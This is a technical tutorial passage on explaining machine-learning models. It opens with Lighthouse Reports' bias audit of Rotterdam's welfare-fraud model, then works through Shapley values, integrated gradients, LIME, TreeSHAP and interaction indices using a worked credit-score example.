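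The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 boosted trees with up to nine questions each. Rotterdam gave the reporters the code and the model file but refused to release the training data. It then disclosed the data by accident, inside a web page of charts.

The reporters ran two kinds of test on every input. First, they compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. Second, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored every person twice. This switching test changes one input at a time, but it starts from thousands of real people instead of a single typical case, so it gives an average effect, as the Morris method does. In both tests, they counted a score as "high risk" if it was above the level that only 10% of people in the training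 data reached. If 17% of a group scored above that level, the group's rate was 1.7 times the expected one.

| Input | Comparing real groups | Switching the input for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women score 0.01 higher on average | Women score almost 0.02 higher on average |
| Parenthood | Parents are high risk at almost 1.7 times the expected rate | 1.09 times the expected rate, with one child |
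| Dutch language requirement | People who have not passed are almost twice as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having passed 720 days ago |

The two tests can give different results because real groups differ in more than one way. The invented score ignores whether someone has just moved. But if 75% of recent movers have late payments, compared with 25% of everyone else, recent movers score 37.5 on average and everyone else scores 22.5. Comparing the groups then shows a 15-point gap, even though changing only the answer about moving doesn't change the score. In Rotterdam, most of the gap between parents and other people came from inputs related to being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

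For gender, by contrast, comparing real groups hid part of the effect. Being recorded as a woman raised the score, but women also tended to have other characteristics that lowered it. When the reporters repeated the tests on artificial data designed to resemble the original, the group comparison gave the wrong direction for the effect. Men were slightly more likely than women to be high risk, but switching people from male to female still clearly raised their scores.

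Age had the largest effect on the score. When only age was changed, the average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. There was very little evidence for these high scores, because the training data contained only 52 people under 27, about 0.4% of the total, although this age group made up nearly 7% of the city's welfare recipients.

Switching several inputs together produced larger gaps. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the reporters changed all those that measured Dutch proficiency, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch. The effects of gender and parenthood were almost independent of each other. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 for people with children and by 0.022 for people without.

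The reporters also built profiles that combined many characteristics. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man. They couldn't test every combination of 315 inputs, so they chose characteristics that had already raised scores in the single-input tests and drew on interviews with recipients. The fivefold gap is therefore close to an extreme case, not a typical difference between two recipients.

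Some inputs couldn't be changed alone without creating an impossible person, such as a parent with no children. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 rules linking inputs in this way and changed the linked inputs together. The standard way of estimating Sobol indices would have broken these rules constantly, because it draws each input independently. Also, when inputs are correlated, their shares of the variance generally don't add up to the total. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that, even with the rules, some of the hypothetical people were unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

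The training data was also unrepresentative. About half of the people in it had a fraud label, compared with around 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The label covered unintentional violations as well as deliberate ones. Scores tended to be higher in the training data than in the real population, which also made the cutoff for "high risk" higher. The reporters tried other cutoffs and got similar results. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, so the findings apply only to the version it used in 2020 and 2021.

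The reporters never received the outcomes of the individual investigations. They could show that the model gave young people and women higher scores, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often or whether the model made more mistakes about them. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud.

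## Dividing one score among its inputs

Attribution divides one case's score, measured from a baseline, among the inputs. An input's share can be very different from the score's sensitivity to that input. Suppose a risk score rises steeply with debt and then levels off, following the formula 1 − e^(−5x), where x runs from 0 for no debt to 1 for the highest debt. A borrower with no debt scores 0 and a borrower at x = 1 scores 0.993. Debt is the only input, so it accounts for the whole difference. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a method based only on the slope would treat debt as nearly irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this point about the same function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

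An input like this is saturated. Both figures are correct. The small slope means paying off a little debt would hardly change the borrower's score, while the attribution of 0.993 means the score is high because of debt.

### The Shapley value

The most common rule for dividing a score among several inputs is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a payoff among cooperating players. When the rule is used to explain a model's score, the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff.

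The analyst first needs a score for each possible set of known inputs. Let v(S) be the expected score when the analyst knows only the applicant's answers to the questions in group S. For the applicant with late payments, high debt and a recent move, v is 30 when the analyst knows nothing, 45 when they know only about the late payments, 40 when they know only about the debt, and 60 when they know about both. Learning about the move never changes v.

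If the analyst reveals late payments first, late payments add 15 points and high debt then adds another 15. In the opposite order, high debt adds 10 and late payments add 20. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the orders, so late payments get 17.5 points, high debt gets 12.5 and the recent move gets zero. These add up to the 30-point difference between this applicant's score and the average.

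For d inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change from revealing i when the analyst already knows S. With three inputs, the share is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if S contains one input and 1/3 if S contains two. For late payments, the sum is 15/3 + 20/6 + 15/6 + 20/3 = 17.5.

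The Shapley value can also be built from the functional ANOVA. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that when inputs are independent, each input receives its main effect, half of every two-input function it belongs to, a third of every three-input function, and so on. For this applicant, the main effects are 15 and 10 and the joint part is 5, so the credits are 15 + 2.5 = 17.5 and 10 + 2.5 = 12.5.

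A linear model has no joint parts to split. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that if the model's inputs are independent, each one's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For example, the earlier score adds 60 points for a past bankruptcy, which one applicant in 1,000 has. Bankruptcy therefore contributes 59.94 points to the score of someone who has been bankrupt and −0.06 to everyone else's, even though its weight is the same for all of them.

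### Choosing the baseline

The analyst can also compare the applicant with one particular case, taking the unknown answers from that case instead of varying them over the population. Suppose the reference case has neither late payments nor high debt and scores 10. Late payments then add 20 points if revealed first and 40 if revealed second, so they are credited with the average, 30. High debt adds 10 or 30 and is credited with 20. The joint term, 20LD, is again split equally, with 10 points going to each input.

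| Compared with | Baseline score | Credit to late payments | Credit to high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with neither | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Someone with late payments only | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Someone with high debt only | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Someone with both | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All four, averaged | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| The three who score below 50, averaged | 20 | 23.3 | 16.7 |

Herren and colleagues show that using several reference cases gives the average of the credits from each one, so the fifth row matches the figures calculated from the population average. The last row may suit a refused applicant better because, with a cutoff at 50, it compares the applicant only with people the lender accepted.

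Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, question using the average as a comparison because there may be no possible case with the average score. Even if there is one, comparing with that case may give a different explanation from comparing with the average. People who have late payments but not high debt score exactly 30, the population average, but comparing the applicant with them gives all the credit to high debt.

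Using the average as the baseline can also produce odd explanations for ordinary cases. An applicant with late payments and low debt scores 30, which equals the average, so the Shapley values sum to zero. Late payments get +12.5 and low debt gets −12.5. Compared with someone who has low debt and no late payments, the same applicant gets +20 for late payments and zero for debt, which is probably closer to what a loan officer would say.

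Analysts sometimes save time by using one artificial reference case with every input at its average value. In the invented score, this would be an applicant with half a late payment and half a high debt, and the credits would still be 17.5 and 12.5. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the shortcut works if the inputs are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning that it only adds up products of different inputs. The shortcut can fail badly for decision trees. Suppose a tree adds 40 points if a borrower uses more than half of a credit limit, and half of the borrowers use 20% while the other half use 60%. Average use is 40%, which adds no points, but the tree adds an average of 20 points across all borrowers. The shortcut would therefore credit a borrower at 60% with 40 points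 instead of 20.

Sarpong and Commey argue that credits should change with the baseline, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. They object only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one set of credits as the only correct one.

### What the axioms rule out

Shapley values are the only credits that satisfy four conditions, called axioms. The applicant's score differs by 50 points from that of someone with neither problem, and each axiom excludes some other plausible way of dividing that difference among the inputs.

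Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. This rules out the simple method of removing one input at a time, which gives 40 points to late payments and 30 to high debt, for a total of 70, which is too high. The same method can also give too little credit. Under the earlier rule that gives 60 to anyone with either problem and 10 to everyone else, removing just one problem from an applicant with both leaves the score at 60, so each input gets zero credit. The Shapley values are 25 each, which add up to the full difference of 50.

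Symmetry requires that two inputs get equal credit if they make the same difference to the score whatever else the analyst knows. This rules out always revealing the inputs in the same order. If the score were just 20LD, for example, a fixed order would give all 20 points to whichever of L and D was revealed last.

Under the null-input axiom, an input that never changes the score receives zero credit. Without this axiom, an analyst could divide the 50 points equally among all three answers and credit the recent move with 16.7 points.

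Linearity requires that when one score is a weighted sum of others, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits. Additivity is the special case of a plain sum. It rules out giving 25 points each to late payments and high debt, a division that satisfies the other three axioms. The score above the baseline is the sum of 20L for late payments, 10D for high debt and 20LD for the two together. Dividing each part equally among the inputs it contains and adding the results gives 20 + 10 = 30 points to late payments and 10 + 10 = 20 to high debt.

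The same steps show why no other division is possible. Any v can be written as a baseline plus a sum of parts, each adding a fixed number of points only when every input in some group is present. Within each part, inputs outside the group get nothing because they are null, and those inside get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, each input's credit must then be the sum of its shares across the parts.

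### The objection to additivity

Symmetry and the null-input axiom are easy to defend as fair, but additivity is harder to defend because there is often no reason to add two models together. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They accept that it suits additive models. Without it, the other axioms would allow a rule that gives equal shares to all inputs that matter, which is uninformative for a linear formula. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some non-additive models.

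Their example is a score that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If even one input is unknown, the expected score is zero, so the entire score is a joint part and every input gets the same share. With two inputs, valued at 1 and 100, the score is 100 and each input gets 50 points. But raising the first input by one unit would add 100 points, while raising the second by one unit would add only 1. The exclusive-or rule for online orders works the same way. A flagged order scores 0.5 above the average, and the billing and delivery countries get 0.25 each.

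One reply is that Shapley values don't depend on additivity. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young derived them from efficiency, symmetry and a condition that machine-learning researchers call consistency. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its credit must not fall. This condition makes sense without adding models together, and it also rules out the 25–25 division. Suppose the lender raises the weight on high debt from 10 to 40. Late payments contribute what they did before, so consistency requires their credit to stay the same, but equal division would raise it from 25 to 40. Lundberg and Lee base their version on consistency and argue that symmetry is then unnecessary. But symmetry is still needed, because assigning credit by revealing the inputs in one fixed order is also consistent and efficient.

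Another reply is that many models are sums. A boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, so its credits can reasonably be the sum of the credits from each tree. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) defend linearity on similar grounds in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, arguing that it preserves any linear structure inside a neural network.

These replies justify the axioms, but they don't solve the problem with the multiplied inputs, since Young's conditions lead to the same credits. The problem is that one number per input can't show how much of the score comes from inputs acting together. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) suggests a practical check, which is to train an additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, Shapley values are generally safe to use. For multiplied inputs and exclusive-or, the best additive model explains none of the variance,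 so both clearly fail the check.

The check is less helpful for a single applicant. An additive formula accounts for 93% of the variance in the invented score, but 20 of the 50 points separating this applicant from someone with neither problem come from the two problems in combination. Interaction indices avoid this difficulty by reporting those 20 points separately.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for neural networks, deal with saturation by averaging slopes between a baseline and the case. The analyst chooses a reference case x′ and moves from it to the actual case x in a straight line, calculating the slope for every input at many points along the way. Each input's credit is its average slope multiplied by the distance it has moved:

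IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far. In the debt example, the slope falls from 5 at the start to 0.034 at the end. If the analyst divides the line into four equal steps and measures the slope in the middle of each, the average is 0.93. With twenty steps it is 0.99, close to the exact credit of 0.993. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 slope calculations are enough in practice.

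The credits from integrated gradients satisfy linearity, the null-input axiom and efficiency, since they add up to the difference between the score and the baseline's score. But they can differ from Shapley values. Suppose a score is the smaller of two quantities, which both start at zero and end at 1 and 3. The quantity that ends at 3 is never the smaller one along the straight line from start to end, so integrated gradients give all the credit to the other. Shapley values give half to each, because the score stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

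Integrated gradients also depend on how the model behaves between real cases. If L and D in the invented formula are treated as continuous, the method gives 30 points to late payments and 20 to high debt. These match the Shapley values when the applicant is compared with someone who has neither. If the lender wrote the last term as 20LD², every real applicant would keep the same score, because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But integrated gradients would now give 26.7 points to late payments and 23.3 to high debt. The Shapley values would not change, which makes them the better choice for yes-or-no inputs.

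In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) used German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, to measure how much the division of joint parts matters. Their method breaks each input's change into small steps and calculates Shapley values for the steps. As the steps get smaller, the result approaches integrated gradients. In 12.3% of cases, the method ranked the inputs differently than splitting joint parts equally did. The choice of how to split them therefore matters in practice, but a different ranking doesn't show which method is better.

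The straight line is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs equally, but other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives sets of axioms that single out the method. One set, for paths that never reverse direction, combines symmetry with the requirement that credits stay the same if an input's unit changes.

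An unsuitable baseline can hide an input's effect. Image researchers often use a completely black image as the baseline, but a pixel that is black in the actual image then has the same value in both and gets no credit, even if its darkness affects the score. The method is also unsuitable for boosted trees because their slopes are zero, so every input would get zero credit.

### Local surrogate models

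*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, which can explain any model's prediction without using slopes. LIME fits a simple model that approximates the original model near the case being explained. The analyst makes many altered copies of the case, typically by replacing some inputs with reference values, and runs the original model on each copy. The analyst then fits a linear formula to the scores, usually limiting it to a few inputs and giving more weight to copies that are more like the original case. The explanation is the formula's weight for each input.

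The result depends on how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the original. For the applicant who scores 60, the altered copies have one or more answers switched to "no". The table shows the fitted weights under three rules.

| Weight of a copy | Late payments | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all copies | 30 | 20 |
| Halved for each switched answer | 33.3 | 23.3 |
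| Divided by ten for each switched answer | 38.2 | 28.2 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, the weights are close to 40 and 30, the effects of removing each problem alone from this applicant. A wide neighbourhood gives the average effects over all the copies. With the halving rule, the weights add up to 56.7 although the scores differ by only 50 points, so LIME doesn't generally satisfy efficiency.

With many inputs, the analyst can run only a random sample of the possible altered copies through the model, and a different sample can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME can still help find faults. In the experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, non-experts used its explanations to pick which of two text classifiers would work better in the real world.

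### Calculating Shapley values

Shapley values require a score for every group of inputs, and d inputs have 2^d groups. Twenty inputs have about a million groups, and Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation at roughly 20 inputs. If a group's score v is an average over many reference cases, calculating it also takes many runs of the model.

The simplest shortcut is to sample random orders. For each order, the analyst starts from a reference case, switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. This is like a path in the Morris method, except that every path ends at the applicant's values. If the reference case has neither problem, late payments add 20 points in half of the orders and 40 in the other half, so the standard deviation is 10 points. After 100 orders, the estimated average of 30 points has a standard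 error of 1 point.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. If a copy keeps s of the applicant's d inputs and takes the rest from the baseline, its weight is

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of d. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, so the fitted formula has to match both the baseline and the applicant's score exactly.

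Without the recent move, the formula for the invented score must start at 10 and end at 60, so the two credits must add up to 50. The copy with only late payments scores 30, which suggests a credit of 20, and the copy with only high debt scores 20, which suggests a credit of 10. Together, these credits are 20 points short of 50. The two copies have equal weight, so the squared errors are smallest when the shortfall is split equally between the credits. The credits are therefore 30 for late payments and 20 for high debt, which are the Shapley values.

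For larger models, KernelSHAP also has to sample groups. According to Herren and colleagues, shap, the widely used software library for these methods, starts with groups that contain one input or all but one, then works towards groups that contain about half the inputs. The first two sizes are enough to get the credits exactly right if no joint part of the model involves more than two inputs. For Rotterdam's 315 inputs, that would be 630 groups instead of 2^315. But the city's trees had up to nine questions in a row, so they could contain larger joint parts, and the credits might then be wrong.

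TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents it as an improvement on the Saabas method, which follows a case down a tree and credits each input with the change in the average score when the tree checks that input. If a tree checks late payments first and then debt, the average goes from 30 to 45 to 60, and each input gets 15 points. If it checks debt first, debt gets 10 and late payments get 20. Both trees give every applicant the same score, so the Saabas credits depend on the order in which the training program arranged the checks. TreeSHAP gives late payments 17.5 points and debt 12.5 for either tree.

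The algorithm can do this quickly because only the inputs in the questions leading to an end point affect whether a case gets there. It goes through each tree once, tracking how groups of different sizes contribute at each branch without listing each group separately. It can then add up the results from all the trees because of linearity. The number of steps grows with the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 end points each and a depth of six questions, this product is 230,400.

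| Method | Models it can explain | Main cost for one case | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Any | 2^d groups | None |
| Random orders | Any | About d runs per order | Sampling |
| KernelSHAP | Any | At least one run per sampled group | Sampling |
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees | Trees × end points × depth² | None |
| Integrated gradients | Models with usable slopes | 20 to 300 slope calculations | Size of the steps |
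| LIME | Any | One run per altered copy | Sampling and imperfect fit |

"None" in the last column refers only to the calculation. The credits still depend on the baseline and on how the analyst removes inputs. TreeSHAP has one version that takes unknown values from a set of reference cases and another that uses the proportions of training cases at each branch. The two can disagree if inputs are correlated. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the version with reference cases by default for tabular data.

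If an organisation needs explanations for very many cases, it can train another model to estimate Shapley values directly. Enouen and Liu describe FastSHAP, which fits one function for all cases instead of running a new regression for each. Their own method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model whose curves provide the estimates. Both are fast once trained, but any errors in the estimator carry over into the credits.

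Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions, which includes stating the output being explained, the baseline, how inputs were removed, and the number of samples. The choice of output matters even for a simple logistic model, which has joint parts in probability but not in log-odds. If the probability of default starts at 10% and two inputs each double the odds, either one adds about 8 percentage points alone but about 13 when the other is already present.

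## Interaction between inputs

Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, as with late payments and high debt in the invented score. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, define the same idea as a failure of additivity, meaning that the score can't be written as the sum of two functions, one that leaves out the first input and one that leaves out the second.

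For two yes-or-no inputs, the interaction is a difference between two differences:

interaction = (score with both − score with only the second) − (score with only the first − score with neither)

The interaction between late payments and high debt is (60 − 20) − (30 − 10) = 20. A recent move has zero interaction with either.

### Interaction and dependence

Interaction is a property of the model, while dependence is an association between inputs among the cases. Either can occur without the other. The table compares the invented score with an additive version that lacks the last term, using two populations. The answers about late payments and debt are independent in one population and match for 80% of applicants in the other, a correlation of 0.6.

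| | Additive score: 10 + 20L + 10D | Invented score: 10 + 20L + 10D + 20LD |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | Interaction 0; people with late payments score 20 points higher on average | Interaction 20; people with late payments score 30 points higher |
| Correlated answers | Interaction 0; people with late payments score 26 points higher | Interaction 20; people with late payments score 42 points higher |

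The correlation changes the gap between the groups but not the interaction. Analysts still confuse the two, partly because some methods mix them. One such method fills in an unknown answer from applicants who share the known one. In the correlated population, this gives the additive score an expected value of 25 when nothing is known, 38 given late payments, 36 given high debt and 40 given both. The apparent interaction is 40 − 38 − 36 + 25 = −9, although the formula only adds. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same kind of distortion for linear functions of correlated, normally distributed inputs.

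When inputs depend on each other in the training data, the model itself can also contain interactions that are absent from the relationship it was meant to learn. For example, if risk rises along a curve with debt, a boosted model can imitate the curve by combining debt with another input that closely follows debt. Friedman and Popescu call such interactions spurious. They discourage them by changing the tree-building program to favor splitting again on an input already used in the same branch.

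Comparing how much variance the inputs explain does not reliably reveal interactions either. In the original population, the interaction makes the two inputs explain 25 more of the variance together than they do separately. If the two answers had a correlation of only 0.077, their overlap would cancel this surplus. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives a more extreme case, X₁ + X₂ + √6 X₁X₂, where the inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Each input explains half of the variance and both together explain all of it, as they would for X₁ + X₂ with independent inputs.

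König and colleagues separate interaction between inputs from dependence between them by first fitting the best additive model, then counting as interaction only what that model can't capture. In their house-price example, longitude and latitude are of limited use alone but very useful together, because together they give the exact location. Distance from the ocean is useful alone, but the coordinates can replace it. A single importance figure for each input would hide this difference.

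### Synergy and redundancy

A positive interaction is called a synergy, and a negative one is called a redundancy. If a rule gives 1 only when both problems are present, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the rule gives 1 when either or both are present, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Each problem alone adds 1, but both together also add only 1, so the interaction subtracts the double count. For the earlier lender, who gives 60 to anyone with either problem and 10 to everyone else, the interaction is −50.

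Redundancy in this sense describes how the inputs affect the score. Late payments and high debt can be redundant under the lender's rule even if they are independent among applicants.

The sign of an interaction alone doesn't identify the model's rule. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives two opposite cases that have the same interaction when the comparison is with the average. Suppose half of applicants have late payments and half, independently, have high debt. If either problem is enough for refusal, 75% of applicants are refused. An applicant with both has one more problem than refusal requires, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If refusal requires both problems, 25% are refused, and an applicant with late payments and low debt has one problem too few. That applicant's chance of refusal is 50% given only the late payments and zero given only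 the low debt, so the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures how much two inputs interact over the whole population. It uses partial dependence functions. To calculate one, the analyst sets one or more inputs to chosen values for every case, leaves the others as they are, and averages the scores. After shifting each function so that it averages zero, the analyst computes

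H² = Σ [F_LD − F_L − F_D]² / Σ F_LD²

where the sums run over the cases. In the order of the first table of scores, F_LD is −20, 0, −10 and 30. The separate effects add up to −25, 5, −5 and 25, so each case differs by 5 points, and H² is 25/350, or about 0.07. This is the interaction's share of the variance in the functional ANOVA.

The denominator of H² covers only the pair being tested, so a trivial interaction can get the highest possible value. Suppose the lender adds 1 point if exactly one of two new, independent answers is yes, and each is yes for half of applicants. H² is 1 for the new pair because neither answer alone changes the average score, but the pair's joint effect accounts for only 0.07% of the score's variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole score to find the interactions that matter most.

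This weakness may explain why H² did poorly on some models in Oh's tests, which used artificial data with known interactions. In random forests, all the pairs that H² ranked highest were true interactions. That share fell to 54% for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks, where small fitting errors can create interactions between unimportant inputs.

### Interaction in one applicant's score

The Shapley interaction index measures interaction for a single case. It averages the difference between differences over groups of other inputs that the analyst might already know:

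I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

As before, v is the expected score given the known inputs, and the sum runs over every group S that contains neither i nor j. For the applicant who scores 60, knowing about the recent move makes no difference. The index is 60 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 if the baseline is someone who has neither problem, and 60 − 45 − 40 + 30 = 5 if the baseline is the average.

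The figures differ because the average applicant already gets some points from the joint term. Writing l = L − ½ and d = D − ½ as before,

20LD = 5 + 10l + 10d + 20ld

For this applicant, l and d are both ½, so each of the four parts is worth 5 points. When the applicant is compared with the average, the first part belongs to the baseline, the next two belong to the separate effects of late payments and high debt, and only the last counts as interaction. All 20 points count as interaction when the comparison is with the reference case, because that case gets nothing from the joint term.

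The baseline can also change the sign of an interaction. An applicant with late payments and low debt has an interaction of −5 against the average, even though the formula's joint term is positive. An interaction figure therefore needs a stated baseline, just as an attribution does.

### When three inputs act together

Several indices differ in how they divide interactions when a model combines more than two inputs. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the axioms behind Shapley values no longer give a unique answer once pairs of inputs get their own values, so each index needs a further condition.

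The Shapley interaction index recursively builds the figure for a pair from the figures for single inputs. It does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that all the figures add up to the difference between the model's score and the baseline. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index that does. When this index is limited to single inputs and pairs, it credits each single input only with its effect by itself and divides all joint effects among the pairs. Faith-Shap also satisfies efficiency, but it uses the same kind of weighted regression as KernelSHAP to choose the single and pair figures whose sums come closest to the model's scores over all groups of inputs.

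The indices agree on the invented score because no term in its formula combines more than two inputs. They can differ on a score that is 12 if an applicant has three particular problems and zero otherwise.

| Index | Each input | Each pair | Sum of all figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap | −2 | 6 | 12 |

Shapley–Taylor is the easiest to read here, since no problem changes the score alone and the pairs share the 12 points. Faith-Shap's negative figures correct for the pairs, which would otherwise add too much when only two problems are present. They don't mean that any problem lowers the score.

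An average can also hide interactions. Suppose a lender gives a score of 1 to anyone with at least two of three problems, and 0 to everyone else. Any two problems have an interaction of 1 if the third is absent and −1 if it is present, so the Shapley interaction index for each pair is zero. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 because it puts more weight on cases where few other inputs are known. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this the more sensible answer for a rule that depends entirely on combinations. But the zero is a correct average of opposite effects, so neither index describes the rule by itself.

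### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a logistic model gives log-odds of −2 to a borrower with neither of two problems, −1 to a borrower with either one and 0 to a borrower with both. Each problem adds 1 whether or not the other is present, so they don't interact on the log-odds scale. The probabilities are 0.119, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.5. One problem raises the probability by 0.150 alone and by 0.231 when the other is present, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.081.

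For a riskier borrower who starts at log-odds of 0, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881, and the interaction is −0.081. The same additive model shows synergy for one borrower and redundancy for another simply because probabilities level off as they approach 1.

Even the invented score's interaction depends on the scale. Late payments triple the score, from 10 to 30 when debt is low and from 20 to 60 when it is high, and high debt doubles the score with or without late payments. If the lender reported the logarithm of the score, the two effects would be additive. Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. In the exclusive-or rule for online orders, changing the billing country raises the flag for some orders and removes it for others, and no such change of scale can make those effects go in the same direction.

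An analyst should say whether an interaction is measured in points, probabilities or log-odds. Log-odds are better for showing how a logistic model combines its inputs, but probabilities may matter more to a lender that sets prices by expected losses.

### Finding the pairs that interact

Rotterdam's 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs and more than 5 million groups of three. Calculating the Shapley interaction index exactly for just one pair means averaging over every group of the remaining inputs, and even a model with 20 inputs has 262,144 such groups. Analysts therefore look first for pairs that are likely to interact.

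A tree model can't contain an interaction between two inputs unless both appear on the same path through some tree, so an analyst can quickly rule out some interactions. But two inputs can share a path without interacting. A tree for the additive score 10 + 20L + 10D can split on late payments (L) and then on debt (D), even though their effects add. Friedman and Popescu point out that interactions in different trees can also cancel, so the analyst has to test the whole model.

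One approach is to test each important input against all the others combined, and then test pairs only among the inputs that interact with something. This catches interactions that pairwise averages miss. Suppose a rule gives 1 if an odd number of three answers are yes, and 0 otherwise. The answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Averaging over the third answer makes every pair appear to have no effect, but testing one answer against the other two shows that it affects the score only in combination with them.

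Oh tested a similar procedure on random forests and boosted trees, with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 inputs. The procedure ranks inputs by how strongly each interacts with all the others, then checks pairs only among the top 12. The ranking step kept all ten interacting inputs, regardless of the total number of inputs. With 50 inputs, the whole procedure took 4.0 seconds per case instead of the 41 seconds a full search took, and found the same 71% of the true pairs. An exact algorithm for tree models found 81% in 3.7 seconds, so screening has little advantage for trees and is more useful for models without such an algorithm.

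For larger models, Dhamdhere and colleagues select inputs with large attributions and examine interactions only among them. This can leave out an important input whose effects cancel. Suppose high debt lowered the invented score by 10 points when revealed before late payments, instead of raising it, and raised it by 10 when revealed after them. Its Shapley value against someone with neither problem would be zero, but its interaction with late payments would still be 20.

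*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which detects interactions between a neural network's inputs and then gives each interaction an attribution. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to find pairs of pixels that interact, then merges them into larger groups. The method relies on the fact that if several inputs interact as a group, every smaller group within it interacts too. Second derivatives can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, so the method uses them only to find interactions, not to measure their importance.

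The estimated interaction in a fitted model is rarely exactly zero, even when the true relationship is additive. To test whether an estimate is more than noise, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the cases and add them back to its predictions. They repeat this to create many artificial datasets with no true interaction, then train the full model on each and recalculate H². If the original H² is well above the values from the artificial datasets, the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance.

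### Is one number per input enough?

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that ordinary Shapley values fully describe a model without interactions, recovering the curve for each input. If the model has interactions, the values mix separate and joint effects. That is why late payments get 17.5 points relative to the average for an applicant with high debt but 12.5 for one with low debt. Someone who sees only these values can't tell why the same answer counts for more in one case.

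Bordt and von Luxburg propose reporting effects for groups of up to n inputs. If no joint effect in the model involves more than n inputs, these effects recover the whole model. But the explanation soon becomes too long to read, because a full explanation of a model with ten inputs can contain 1,023 separate and joint effects. They also found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among many inputs at once. One number per input is easier to read, but it can't describe how such a model works.

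Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, propose keeping the single number for each input but also splitting it into the input's own effect and the effects of other inputs on that number. Compared with someone who has neither problem, the 30 points for late payments split into 20 from late payments alone and 10 that depend on high debt. The 20 points for high debt split into 10 from high debt alone and 10 that depend on late payments.

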